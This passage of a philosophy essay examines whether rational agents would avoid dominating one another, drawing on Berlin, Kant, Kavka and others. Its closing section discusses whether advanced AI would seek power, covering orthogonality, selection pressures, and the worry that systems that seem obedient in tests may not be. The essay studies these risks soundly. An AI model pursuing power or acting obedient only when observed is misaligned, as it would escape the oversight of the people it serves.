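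The rationalists in Berlin's reconstruction would answer that there is only one correct judgment about the quarry, and that Tom would share it if he were rational too. A value pluralist would deny that the choice between safety and independence has only one correct answer. If the pluralist is right, the giant and Tom might both be reasonable and still disagree, and the giant would get his way every time.

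The giant could offer Tom the kind of control that the drinker had over his friend, for example by agreeing to enter the quarry only when the quarrymen ring a bell. If the drinker's friend broke her promise, he could probably get his key back or call a locksmith. Tom could not keep a giant out of the quarry, so he would still have to rely on the giant to keep his word.

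## Whether fully rational people would disagree and need enforced law

If the giant and Tom can disagree about the quarry without either of them reasoning badly, then Berlin's rationalists were wrong to assume that the ends of all rational beings fit into one harmonious pattern. Berlin thought politics itself depended on whether people disagree about ends. At the start of his lecture, he imagined someone objecting that even a society of "saintly anarchists", who never clash over ultimate purposes, would have constitutional problems to solve. He replied that people who agree on ends have only technical questions left, which experts can settle as engineers or doctors do.

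### The dam

Suppose the river in Anna's valley floods badly every few decades. A dam would stop the floods, but it would submerge the upper hamlet, including the homes of twenty families and the graves of their ancestors. Miriam wants the dam because it would save lives. Joel opposes it because he thinks nobody may destroy one community to make another safer. They agree about how many people the floods kill and what the dam would do to the families, and each admits the other is defending something valuable.

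A value pluralist can say that both are right about what matters and that there is no single correct ranking of the two. Berlin wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, that we face choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and that we cannot achieve some without sacrificing others. Better houses elsewhere would make up for part of what the families lose, but not for the place itself.

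Berlin argued that ordinary experience gives us no reason to think all good things are compatible, so only an a priori guarantee could support the rationalists' belief in harmony. A rationalist might answer that we have only experienced people who reason imperfectly. The correct ranking of goods may exist although nobody has found it, just as theorems were true before anyone proved them. That is possible, but the rationalist still needs a reason to expect one, such as Spinoza's theory of the highest good.

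Pluralism is unproven too, and Berlin's version of it has many ambiguities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But even a modest version is enough to cast doubt on the rationalists' claim that fully rational people would agree. Reason might rule out many options, such as flooding the hamlet without warning, and still not settle the choice between Miriam's plan and Joel's.

Even if there is one correct answer about the dam, rational people may not agree on what it is. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called the reasons why reasonable people keep disagreeing the "burdens of judgment". The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who accept the same considerations may weigh them differently. Concepts such as "home" and "consent" are vague in hard cases. People's whole life experience affects how they assess evidence and values. Both sides are often supported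 by different kinds of considerations, which are hard to compare. And no society has room for every value, so it has to choose among them.

Perfect reasoners would escape some of these burdens, since complicated hydrology would not confuse them. They could also share what they had learned from experience, which would help to the extent that experience is evidence. The remaining burdens look harder to escape, since the same land can't be both a reservoir and a hamlet, however well people reason.

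### What Aumann proved about disagreement

A theorem in game theory seems to support the rationalists. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who have the same priors, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before either receives private information. Their posteriors are the probabilities they assign afterwards. The theorem states that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

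Suppose Miriam and Joel both start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the rock under the dam site is sound. Each privately orders a test that gives the right answer three times in four, and the tests' errors are independent. Miriam's test is favourable, so she now thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the rock is sound. Joel's is unfavourable, so he puts the chance at 25 per cent. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The results cancel out, and both return to 50 per cent. If Miriam stayed at 75, she would be ignoring evidence that she knows Joel has.

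The theorem depends heavily on the shared prior. According to the Econlib summary of Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?*, people have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Harsanyi thought rational people would have common priors, but two people can each have coherent probabilities and still start from different ones.

Aumann's theorem also covers only beliefs about events. Miriam and Joel can agree on a probability of 50 per cent, and on how many lives the dam would save if it held, and still weigh the lives against the hamlet differently. A rationalist could try to extend the theorem by treating "the dam ought to be built" as a proposition with a probability. If there were always a fact about what ought to be done, and everyone started with the same prior about such facts, the theorem would apply to moral beliefs too. But pluralists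 deny that there is always such a fact, and assuming a shared prior means assuming much of the moral agreement the rationalist was trying to establish.

### Disagreement, conflict and domination

People disagree when they hold incompatible judgments, and they are in conflict when they pursue outcomes that cannot both happen. Miriam and Joel could disagree for years about a dam on another continent without being in conflict. Clara and Hugo were in conflict over a single dose of medicine, although they agreed on every relevant fact and had the same highest good.

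Estlund (2017) similarly argues in *Prime Justice* that questions of justice can arise among morally flawless people. In his example, two neighbours would each benefit from getting most of the water in a stream, so their interests conflict before either has done anything wrong or selfish. If he is right, Berlin dismissed the objection about saintly anarchists too quickly, because people who agree about the purpose of life would still have to decide how to divide the water.

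Disagreement and conflict do not have to lead to domination. If Joel loses the valley's vote on the dam, Miriam does not gain the power to interfere with him whenever she likes. The no-domination assumption could therefore be true even though rational ends do not harmonise, as long as rational people could settle their conflicts without giving anyone uncontrolled power.

### Settling disputes by argument alone

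The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a way of settling disputes without the influence of power, which he called discourse free of domination. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he set out rules that he thought people already presuppose when they seriously try to convince others. Everyone who can speak and act may take part. Anyone may make or question any claim and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may prevent people from using these rights. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in such a discussion.

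Under these rules, the giant could not carry Tom out of the quarry on his own judgment alone, and Miriam would have to hear from the twenty families herself instead of imagining what they would say. But the rules do not guarantee agreement. Habermas recognised that in some disputes no norm serves everyone's interests equally, and for those he accepted bargaining under fair conditions. Miriam and Joel might understand each other completely and still disagree. As long as they keep talking, there is no dam, so Joel gets what he wants and the people downstream bear the risk.

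The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that no discussion could remove power from politics. In her view, every social order excludes an alternative that people could have chosen, and any consensus reflects a temporary balance of power. If the valley builds the dam and calls the decision the outcome of reason, it implies that Joel's side was unreasonable as well as outnumbered. Mouffe wanted democracies to admit that such conflicts are permanent and to let opponents fight them as adversaries who accept each other's right to disagree.

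This is a good objection to the rationalists in Berlin's reconstruction, who thought that every such question had one true answer. It is a weaker objection to the no-domination assumption, because a decision that binds everyone involves power but need not involve domination. The French philosopher Michel Foucault drew a similar distinction in a 1984 interview, *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*. He thought Habermas's ideal was utopian, because people exercise power whenever they try to direct one another's conduct. But he did not think this was bad in itself, and saw nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than her pupils telling them what to do. He used "domination" only for relations so rigid that the weaker side has almost no room to change them.

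Foucault judges domination by how fixed a relation is, and Pettit by whether the people subject to a power control it. The two tests often give the same result. A majority that must follow published rules and may lose the next vote has power over Joel but does not dominate him. It would dominate him if it could cancel that vote. The reservoir may be permanent even if the majority later loses power.

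### Ruling people who do no wrong

In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 96, article 4), the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas (1225–74) asked whether human beings would have ruled over one another if they had never sinned. He distinguished two kinds of mastery. A master directs a slave for the master's own benefit. Because this is painful for the slave, Aquinas thought it could not have existed among innocent people. But someone can also direct free people towards their own good or the common good, and he thought innocent people would have had rulers of this kind.

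He gave two reasons. First, human beings are social, and people acting separately pursue different things, so a society needs someone to look after what is good for all. Second, if one person had more knowledge and justice than the rest, it would be wrong not to use these for the others' benefit.

The first reason is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on anyone having vices. Even perfectly virtuous farmers along the same river need to know which day to open the floodgates, and acting on the same day may matter more than which day it is. The second reason shows that a wise person should help, which he can do by giving advice. Aquinas also distinguished the two kinds of rule by their purpose, so a ruler who aims at the common good but whom nobody can check would pass his test and fail Pettit's.

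Innocent people might follow such a ruler without any threats. As *Domination and enforcement* points out, a society could have rules, courts and procedures for changing its rules, and everyone could follow them voluntarily. Enforcement takes away a person's other options, or makes them too unattractive to choose, so that she complies whether or not she wants to. Showing that fully rational people need rules therefore doesn't show that they need enforced law.

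### Kant on judging one's own case

Kant argued in section 44 of the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), that without public law, even good and law-abiding people could never be secure against violence from one another. Each would have a right to do what seemed right to him, whatever anyone else thought.

Suppose that Anna and Ruth own land on opposite sides of a stream, and a flood moves the stream fifty metres east. Anna sincerely believes that the boundary has moved with it, and Ruth just as sincerely disagrees. If Anna ploughs the strip between the old and new courses, or Ruth stops her, one woman's opinion determines how much land the other owns.

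In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein (2009) explains why Kant thought better reasoning could not solve this problem. A general rule does not settle how it applies to a particular case, and a second rule for applying the first would need a third, and so on without end. Anna and Ruth may happen to agree or be too sensible to fight, but in Kant's view neither has a secure right to the strip until somebody can decide for both of them.

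Ripstein identifies two further problems in Kant's account. The first is that when someone fences off unowned land, everyone else acquires a new duty to keep out, although they had no say in it. Kant thought that one person's will could not create such a duty for others unless a public authority had empowered him to do so in everyone's name. The second problem is assurance. Kant worried that a person who has to respect others' property, with no guarantee that they will respect his, is serving their purposes on unequal terms, whereas Hobbes feared that whoever performed his part of a bargain first would be exploited.

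In Kant's view, Anna and Ruth would "do each other no wrong" by fighting over the strip, since they have no settled rights to violate. But they would do "wrong in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in a condition where nobody's rights are secure. Kant concluded that Anna may force Ruth to join her under a common authority.

The stream example strongly supports the need for a common judge. It supports enforcement less strongly, because if both women want to do right, they can appoint a surveyor and the loser can give up the strip. Kant once took a similar view. In lectures that Ripstein quotes but does not regard as Kant's considered position, he said that a civil state would be unnecessary if everyone had the same insight into right and the same good will. Both conditions matter here, because Anna and Ruth share good will but not insight.

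Kant's later answer would be that Anna's right to the strip then depends on Ruth's willingness to comply. But rights under a state also depend on people's willingness to comply. *Domination and enforcement* argues that a state can't free people from this dependence, because it would have to give them control that doesn't rely on the cooperation of the powerful. If Ruth and her friends are strong enough to take the strip together, they may also be strong enough to ignore the court.

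Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that if nobody has genuine property rights before a state exists, those rights cannot create a duty to found one. Founding a state also imposes duties on people who never agreed to them, which was Kant's complaint about fencing off land. They do not claim to have proved that people would be freer without a state, which they treat as partly an empirical question. Hanna (2017), in *Why The Better Angels of Our Nature Must Hate the State*, sees a gap between Kant's liberal political theory and his ethics, which Hanna considers anarchist. Kant's kingdom of ends, which has laws but no police, fits the anarchist reading.

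### Kavka's angels

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka made his case without relying on Kant's theory of rights. James Madison had written in *The Federalist* that men would need no government if they were angels. Kavka replied that angels might still disagree about morality. His angels sincerely try to do right, but they are fallible. They may differ about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means or how a principle applies to a case.

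Kavka first considered two types of angel: compromisers, who are willing to meet opponents halfway, and uncompromisers, who will settle a moral dispute only on their own terms. He assumed that whichever disposition works better tends to spread, either because people switch to it or because newcomers learn it from those who have succeeded. He did not think copying success this way had to be immoral, because an angel can have either disposition.

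Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of angels has five disputes, and that each angel values the outcomes by how well they fit her own view of what is right. A dispute is worth 6 to her if her terms prevail, 4 if the two compromise, 2 if the dispute remains unresolved and 1 if she gives way. The table gives each type's total over the five disputes. It includes a third type, avengers, who compromise with everyone except those who have previously refused to compromise with them.

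| | Against a compromiser | Against an uncompromiser | Against an avenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compromiser** | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| **Uncompromiser** | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| **Avenger** | 20 | 9 | 20 |

If there are only compromisers and uncompromisers, the uncompromisers do better whoever they meet, so their disposition spreads. Once everyone adopts it, each angel gets 10 from each opponent instead of 20. The result is worse by everyone's own moral standards, although nobody has acted selfishly.

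Avengers can prevent this if there are enough of them. An avenger gives way to an uncompromiser only once, and gets the full benefit of compromise with other avengers. With these numbers, in a population of the two types, avengers do better than uncompromisers when they make up more than one-seventh, and worse below that share. There are therefore two stable outcomes, all avengers or all uncompromisers.

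Kavka took the three types from the suckers, cheats and grudgers in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He noted that over a very long time the population might alternate between the two outcomes, because avengers and compromisers behave identically when there is nobody to take revenge on. Compromisers might then multiply by chance, and once they made up more than three-eighths of the population, a new uncompromiser would do better than anyone else.

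Kavka thought a government would break this cycle. It could impose a final decision, assure angels who accepted a compromise that others would keep to it, and penalize resistance and usually make it pointless.

### Whether angels could do without a state

In *Why not anarchism?*, Brennan and Freiman (2022) argue that a fully just society would have no state, that is, no body that claims a monopoly on legitimate coercion and has the power to maintain it. They imagine a camping trip on which everyone helps out, follows the customs of the campsite and discusses new rules when necessary. The campers want guards with sharp sticks only after they start to distrust one another. Brennan and Freiman defend this view against Rawls, Estlund and Kavka.

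Rawls argued that even people with the same sense of justice need enforcement, because each will do his share only if he is confident that others will do theirs. Brennan and Freiman answer with a type of contract. Suppose that a project costs $100,000 and its organiser asks people for $100 each. If too few contribute, she returns everyone's money with a $10 bonus. A person who expects the project to fail gains by contributing, and so does a person whose contribution would make it succeed, if the project is worth more than $100 to that person. Someone who thinks it will succeed without her could still gain by not contributing, but a just person doesn't want to free-ride.

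Brennan and Freiman also point out that a democratic state has its own assurance problem, because each citizen may wonder whether others will bother to vote well. They think that in a just society everyone would probably know that everyone else was just, as people now know that everyone is mortal. This comparison overstates how sure people could be, since motives are harder to observe than deaths, but generations of good conduct without police would be strong evidence that people were just.

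Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), describes a stateless town whose people suspect a shopkeeper of burning down a rival's shop and punish her themselves. Brennan and Freiman reply that both the suspicion and the punishment depend on vice. In a town where nobody had ever committed arson, people would assume the fire was an accident. This reply doesn't cover honest disputes, such as the one about the stream. For those they suggest private arbitration, which baseball players and their teams already use to settle salaries.

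Arbitration would probably satisfy Anna and Ruth, but Kavka explained why it might not satisfy every angel. Angels who value something above keeping agreements will either refuse to promise to accept the arbitrator's decision or break that promise when the decision threatens what they value. If the arbitrator can force them to comply, the angels have in effect set up a government.

Brennan and Freiman's first answer is that such zealots are not morally perfect. Good people would look for a peaceful way out once they saw that others were ready to threaten them with violence to stop their conflict. Their second answer is that a state only moves the conflict to elections. Zealots who would accept losing an election would also accept losing a vote held without a state, and if they would not accept losing, the state has not brought peace. Brennan and Freiman think the case for anarchism is at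 worst as strong as the case for a state, and that a tie favors anarchism because coercion needs a justification.

The first answer is plausible for a zealot who just wants to get her way, but less so for Joel. Suppose he sincerely believes that flooding the hamlet would be as wrong as driving the families out at gunpoint. Accepting a vote would then mean letting a majority decide whether to commit a serious wrong, so he chains himself to the machinery. Few people think less of those who hid fugitive slaves for refusing to compromise with the slave-catchers. Saying that Joel is mistaken about the dam would not help Brennan and Freiman, because they accept for the sake of argument that morally perfect people can make honest moral mistakes. They therefore need to claim that a good person always puts peaceful settlement above preventing what he believes to be a grave wrong. A pluralist would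 deny that reason requires this ranking of values.

In their second answer, Brennan and Freiman overlook how force changes a zealot's options. Joel may reject a voluntary vote because he can still save the hamlet by blocking the machinery. With the same convictions, he might give way to a state, because the police would remove him within the hour and the families would gain nothing. Their dilemma does not allow for someone who would accept the state's decision but not the voluntary vote. It works better if Joel thinks he must resist whatever the result, or if half the valley agrees with him, since the police may then be divided too.

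Kavka's argument is weak where it claims that an uncompromising disposition would spread. Perfectly rational angels could foresee that they would all end up with 10 instead of 20, and would have good reason to agree in advance to compromise. A lower dam, for example, might prevent most of the deaths and spare most of the houses. But such an agreement helps only if the angels keep it in the disputes they care about most, where Kavka expected some of them to break it. Many philosophers have thought that people find it harder to compromise over principles than over interests. Räikkä (2025) re-examines this assumption in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*

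Rational people with good but differing values might therefore need some enforced law, although Kavka has not shown that they must. If they do, a force strong enough to remove Joel from the machinery could also remove anyone else from anywhere. To avoid being dominated by that force, they would have to control it while disagreeing about what it should be used for.

### A nation of devils

Kant thought that a good constitution did not depend on good people. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided that they had understanding. Each devil needs general laws for his own preservation but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. They must therefore design a constitution under which their selfish inclinations check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had none.

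This is the clearest case of the "ineffective" half of Berlin's formula, because the devils keep whatever desire to dominate they started with. They need only use reason to see that each of them is safer under law and to design institutions that work.

The design has to cover officials, who are devils too. Suppose a judge's post is worth 40 to him, somebody offers him a bribe of 30, and any inspector who finds out will receive 15 for reporting it. If one inspector finds out, the judge can take the bribe, pay the inspector 20 to keep quiet, and still be 10 better off. If three find out, their silence will cost him more than 45, so he does better to refuse. But someone has to appoint the inspectors and pay the rewards. If the judge and the three inspectors work together for years, they may also learn to trust one another enough to share the bribes.

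Kant had seen this difficulty a decade earlier in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), where he wrote that man is an animal who needs a master, but that any master he finds will be another animal who needs a master. He thought this made a perfect solution impossible, and added that nothing entirely straight could be made from wood as crooked as humanity. Dividing power among several bodies helps, because then no single devil checks the others without being checked himself. But this works only while each expects enough of the others to keep doing their part.

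The devils' constitution also works only if every devil needs the law, and Conrad does not need it because he has guards. Better reasoning would only help him find loopholes in any constitution the others imposed on him.

Threats work on devils because devils want to preserve themselves, but threats may not work on Joel if he thinks saving the hamlet is worth dying for.

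## How the assumption has been used to justify rule over the less rational

If a rationalist ruler cannot frighten Joel, she can instead say that he does not really want to stop the dam, because he would welcome it if he were fully rational. By this argument, the police who drag him from the machinery are only helping him to do what his own reason requires. Berlin thought arguments of this kind had turned a doctrine of individual freedom into a defence of despotism.

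The no-domination assumption is about how perfectly rational people would treat one another. It implies nothing about what they may do to less rational people, so the argument for ruling them needs several further premises, some of which are false.

### From rational consent to compulsion

Berlin told the story as a gradual change in what rationalist thinkers believed. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

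1. A law is rational if every fully rational person would accept it.
2. Someone who obeys a law that his own reason would accept is obeying himself, so the law does not make him less free.
3. Most people are not yet rational enough to recognise such laws.
4. A few wise people do recognise them, and therefore know what everyone else would want if they were rational.
5. What a person would want if he were rational is what he really wants now.
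6. When the wise compel the others, they are giving them what they really want, which is not tyranny.
7. Anyone who resists shows by resisting that he is not yet rational.

Berlin described the steps that led to this position as "historically and psychologically intelligible", even if they were not logically valid. They are intelligible because they resemble forms of coercion that most people accept. Parents send children to school before the children can see the point of it, and governments have forced people to be vaccinated against smallpox. Even John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English defender of individual liberty, thought that we may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him.

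### Fichte and Comte

Berlin's main example was the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814), who began as a follower of Kant. Berlin quoted late writings in which Fichte called compulsion "a kind of education", promised that the pupil would later recognise the reasons for it, and wrote that "No one has ... rights against reason".

These lines are fragments, but Fichte made a similar demand in his *Addresses to the German Nation* (1808). *Den Schülern freiheitliche Mores lehren*, an article from the German civil-liberties organisation Humanistische Union, quotes the second address. Fichte says there that the new education must completely destroy the freedom of the pupils' will and make it impossible for them to decide otherwise, so that others can rely on them. A reviewer objected in the same year that nobody could call the results decisions any more.

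Fichte wanted the compulsion to be temporary. Morujão's *El problema de la educación en la Staatslehre de 1813* connects the theory of education in Fichte's 1813 lectures on the state with his view of ethics and politics. In those lectures, Fichte held that whoever compels people must also educate them, so that they eventually need no compulsion. But someone has to decide when they have learned enough. If the rulers decide, they can always prolong their rule by finding that people need more education. Bakunin expected Marx's followers to set up a dictatorship that they would call temporary but prolong in this way.

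Later agreement also fails to justify compulsion if the people compelled were left unable to conclude that it was wrong. A child who had to learn arithmetic can check as an adult that the teacher was right. But suppose Miriam's party sends the valley's children to a school that leaves them unable to oppose the dam. At twenty they will all approve of it, but they would have approved just as warmly if it had been a disaster.

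Berlin quotes the French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) as asking why we should allow free thinking in morals or politics if we do not allow it in chemistry or biology. Comte's own wording, in an 1822 plan for reorganising society, is milder. He wrote that there is no freedom of conscience in astronomy, physics or chemistry, in the sense that everyone would find it absurd not to trust the principles that competent people have established. He thought politics differed only because its old principles had collapsed and new ones had not yet formed.

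Comte was describing trust in chemists, which does not depend on imprisoning people who doubt them. Chemists earn that trust by letting critics repeat their experiments, so the comparison supports free inquiry in politics more than it undermines it. If the value pluralists are right, political experts could not settle the dispute between Miriam and Joel either.

### Where the argument fails

The most obvious error is the claim that a person really wants whatever he would want if he were rational. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, similarly writes that paternalists put a hypothetical self before the actual one. Suppose Tom drinks too much. With perfect self-control, he would want to keep a bottle of brandy in the house for guests. But he lacks that self-control, so putting a bottle in his cupboard would not help him. What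 a better version of Tom would want may not be good for the actual Tom, let alone what he wants.

Mill's example of a man stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge is different because the man already wants to stay out of the river. Whoever stops him is guessing about a desire he has now, and could check that guess by warning him if there were time.

Berlin accepted that someone may coerce others for their own good, and that this may occasionally even enlarge their liberty, but he held that they are still being coerced. A father may be right to hold down a screaming child for a vaccination, but he would be wrong to tell her that she is restraining herself.

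The claim about resistance is also invalid. If rational people accept all rational laws and Joel rejects this one, then either Joel is not fully rational or the law is not. To blame Joel, the ruler must assume that her law is rational, and as Berlin pointed out, she can check this only by consulting her own reason. The rationalists replied that it does not matter whose reason she consults, because reason gives the same answer in every mind. But if that is true, a disagreement between Joel and the ruler shows only that one of them is mistaken, and Joel can say that it is the ruler.

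A ruler who admits that she could be wrong should become less sure of a law when her subjects object to it. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that a law is right. Eighty per cent of her subjects are reasonable and, as the rationalists assume, accept right laws and object to wrong ones. The rest object half the time, whatever the law. If she asks one subject at random and he objects, she should now be only 50 per cent sure that the law is right. If a second also objects, she should be only 10 per cent sure. But if she started out certain, no number of objections will change her mind, and she will conclude that every objector is unreasonable.

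The belief that reason is the same in everyone therefore does not lead to despotism by itself. It even gives rulers grounds to take objections seriously. A ruler who moves from "rational people would agree to this" to "I may impose it on you now" must also assume that *she* is the one entitled to judge what rational people would agree to.

Superior knowledge would not be enough to establish that premise. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule. A doctor may know better than Tom what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to lock up his food. There are exceptions, such as small children, but the rationalist would have to show that ordinary adults are enough like small children.

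### Kant on guardians and unripe peoples

Kant would have rejected most of the argument. Berlin acknowledged this, noting that Kant thought there could be no experts in morality, because morality requires only the correct use of a capacity everyone has. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant wrote that nobody may force him to be happy in someone else's way, and he called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, from the same year, he objected to people who say that serfs or whole nations are not yet ripe for freedom. He argued that on that principle freedom would never come, because people can learn to use it only by being free.

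But Berlin thought that Kant, when he turned to politics, had "opened wide" the door to rule by experts. Kant held that a law is just if a whole people *could* agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. In his example, a war tax that falls on some landowners but exempts others of the same class is unjust, because the people could not all agree to it. If the tax falls on everyone in proportion, they may not call it unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since that is not for them to judge.

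Berlin was right that this leaves much to the ruler's judgment, especially as Kant denied that subjects may ever rebel. He was less fair about the test's purpose. Kant used it to rule out laws that no people could accept, such as those granting hereditary privileges, and he did not think the state should force its citizens to be virtuous. He also insisted that subjects must be free to criticise the government in print, because supposing that a ruler could never be mistaken would credit him with divine inspiration. So Kant rejected the premise that the argument for compulsion needs, although he allowed subjects nothing beyond written criticism to correct a ruler who ignored them.

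### Taylor's defence of positive liberty

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that fear of this argument had led liberals to take too simple a view of freedom. In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, he complained that both sides in the debate attack near-caricatures of each other. Defenders of negative liberty often measure freedom by how many things other people prevent us from doing. Taylor replied that some of these things matter more than others. Communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights. Its government may well have obstructed fewer actions a day than London's traffic lights did, but Albanians were not freer than Londoners.

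If some purposes matter more than others, a person's own motives can also get in the way of the important ones. RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011) gives spite as an example. In Taylor's view, a man whose spite keeps damaging a marriage he values is less free than he would be without the spite, and others may notice this before he does. Taylor therefore denied that each of us has the final word on whether we are free.

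Taylor thought we could accept this without going on to justify compulsion, though it sounds like the first step in that argument. A wise friend who knows us well may give us good advice, but no official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting us right, because people differ too much in what fulfils them.

That is a good answer for anyone who accepts that people differ in this way. The rationalists in Berlin's reconstruction did not, because they held that all rational beings obey the laws of one shared nature. If they were right, an official doctrine of fulfilment could exist, and Taylor would have to object to the officials' authority instead of their knowledge. The diversity of human ends, rather than the idea of self-mastery, keeps his version of positive liberty from justifying rule by officials.

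Doyle argues in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty* that Taylor's criticism fails and that Taylor's own conception of freedom is incoherent. A defender of negative liberty could say that the spiteful husband is unable to behave well, rather than unfree, just as Berlin said that a man who cannot jump ten feet in the air is not enslaved.

But the danger remains even without the idea of positive liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement, until they could learn from free and equal discussion. Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years. He needed to claim only that people like him could judge which nations were ready for liberty, and he did not pretend that Indians who obeyed British officials were obeying their own real selves.

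### Whether Berlin misread Rousseau and Hegel

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that the community will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that this means only that it will force him to be free. Rousseau then explained that the arrangement protects each citizen from personal dependence. The philosopher Frederick Neuhouser has argued that this is the freedom Rousseau had in mind, although the phrase alone seems to fit Berlin's account. On Neuhouser's reading, the law that compels Conrad to release his labourers also protects Conrad from anyone stronger.

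Rousseau did not give power to the wise either, so Berlin's account of rule by an elite fits him poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* presents the general will as a form of collective self-rule, and Rousseau's lawgiver, who drafts a new people's laws, has no authority to enact them.

His underlying worry is easier to defend. Rousseau wrote that when a vote goes against me, it proves only that I was mistaken about the general will. He added that this holds only while citizens still care about the common good. But even if Joel loses a vote among such citizens, Rousseau would expect him to conclude that he had been wrong about the hamlet, though the vote showed only that he had fewer supporters.

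Hegel's defenders, such as Allen Wood, have a similar case for rejecting the old picture of him as an apologist for authoritarian government. In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel wrote that a person's highest right is to recognise nothing they do not see to be rational, and he criticised Plato's ideal city for leaving no room for individual freedom. Yet he immediately added that a person's insight may be mistaken, and that what is objectively rational keeps its authority over them. That is true of mathematics, and perhaps of morality. In politics, it again leaves open who decides what is objectively rational, and Hegel relied heavily on trained civil servants.

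### Room for a reasonable objection

So far the arithmetic about objections has assumed, as the rationalists do, that reasonable people accept every right law. Joel's case is harder for the rationalists because, if the pluralists are right, he and the ruler may both be reasonable. Someone who believes that all conflict comes from unreason has to say that one of them is irrational, and a ruler who gets to decide which one will pick Joel.

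Soviet psychiatry provides an extreme example. In 1969 the police arrested Pyotr Grigorenko, a retired general who had campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported. Psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. A second panel, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, diagnosed a paranoid development of the personality and listed his "reformist ideas" among the signs. The authorities then kept him in psychiatric hospitals until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him after he emigrated found no mental illness. The Moscow panel may have been following orders, but its diagnosis allowed officials to treat his criticisms as symptoms instead of answering them.

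A court that publishes dissenting opinions treats the losing side differently. Suppose the valley's judges allow the dam by three votes to two. The two judges who agreed with Joel publish their reasons beside the judgment, where a later court can take them up. The police may still have to pull Joel off the machinery, but nobody needs to claim that he was irrational or that he secretly wanted to go.

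## Whether more capable AI systems would lack a drive to dominate

Perfectly rational people do not exist, but engineers keep building machines that reason better than earlier ones. Some writers argue that such machines would not try to rule us, because the drive to dominate comes from evolution and machines have not evolved. Others, following Kant, hold that any agent that really acts for reasons must respect other agents.

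### A drive that intelligence does not supply

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that an intelligent machine would not want to take over the world. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which means the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured creatures that survived and reproduced. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and so have more offspring, which is why we tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together. A machine that never had to compete for survival has no urge to dominate unless somebody gives it one.

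Zador and LeCun supported this by comparing male and female elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes belong to the same highly intelligent species, so intelligence can hardly explain the difference.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). He wrote that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize cattle. He thought a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of AI tyranny project "a parochial alpha-male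 psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

This is a good argument against the fear that intelligence itself produces a wish for power. The licensing officer's taste for making applicants grovel came from evolution or his upbringing, and a machine with a different history need not share it. But the argument doesn't support Berlin's rationalists, who thought that reason would bring people's ends into harmony, because if intelligence supplies no goals, it doesn't supply peaceful ones either.

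The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) holds that intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant agent might want only to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which is close to instrumental rationality. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the thesis implies that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have any aversion to power.

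Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which is also sceptical of AI takeover, disputes the claim that machines escape evolution, pointing out that natural selection works on computer programs as well as on animals. Whatever best survives our attempts to destroy it leaves the most copies, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria do. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. The article replies that AI development so far is more like domestication, since people choose which systems to copy and can select for docility. It agrees with Hendrycks that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

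If that is right, the reassurance from evolution lasts only as long as people control which systems get copied. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe, so a company that keeps the systems that seem obedient in tests may end up with systems that are not obedient.

### Why a machine might want power anyway

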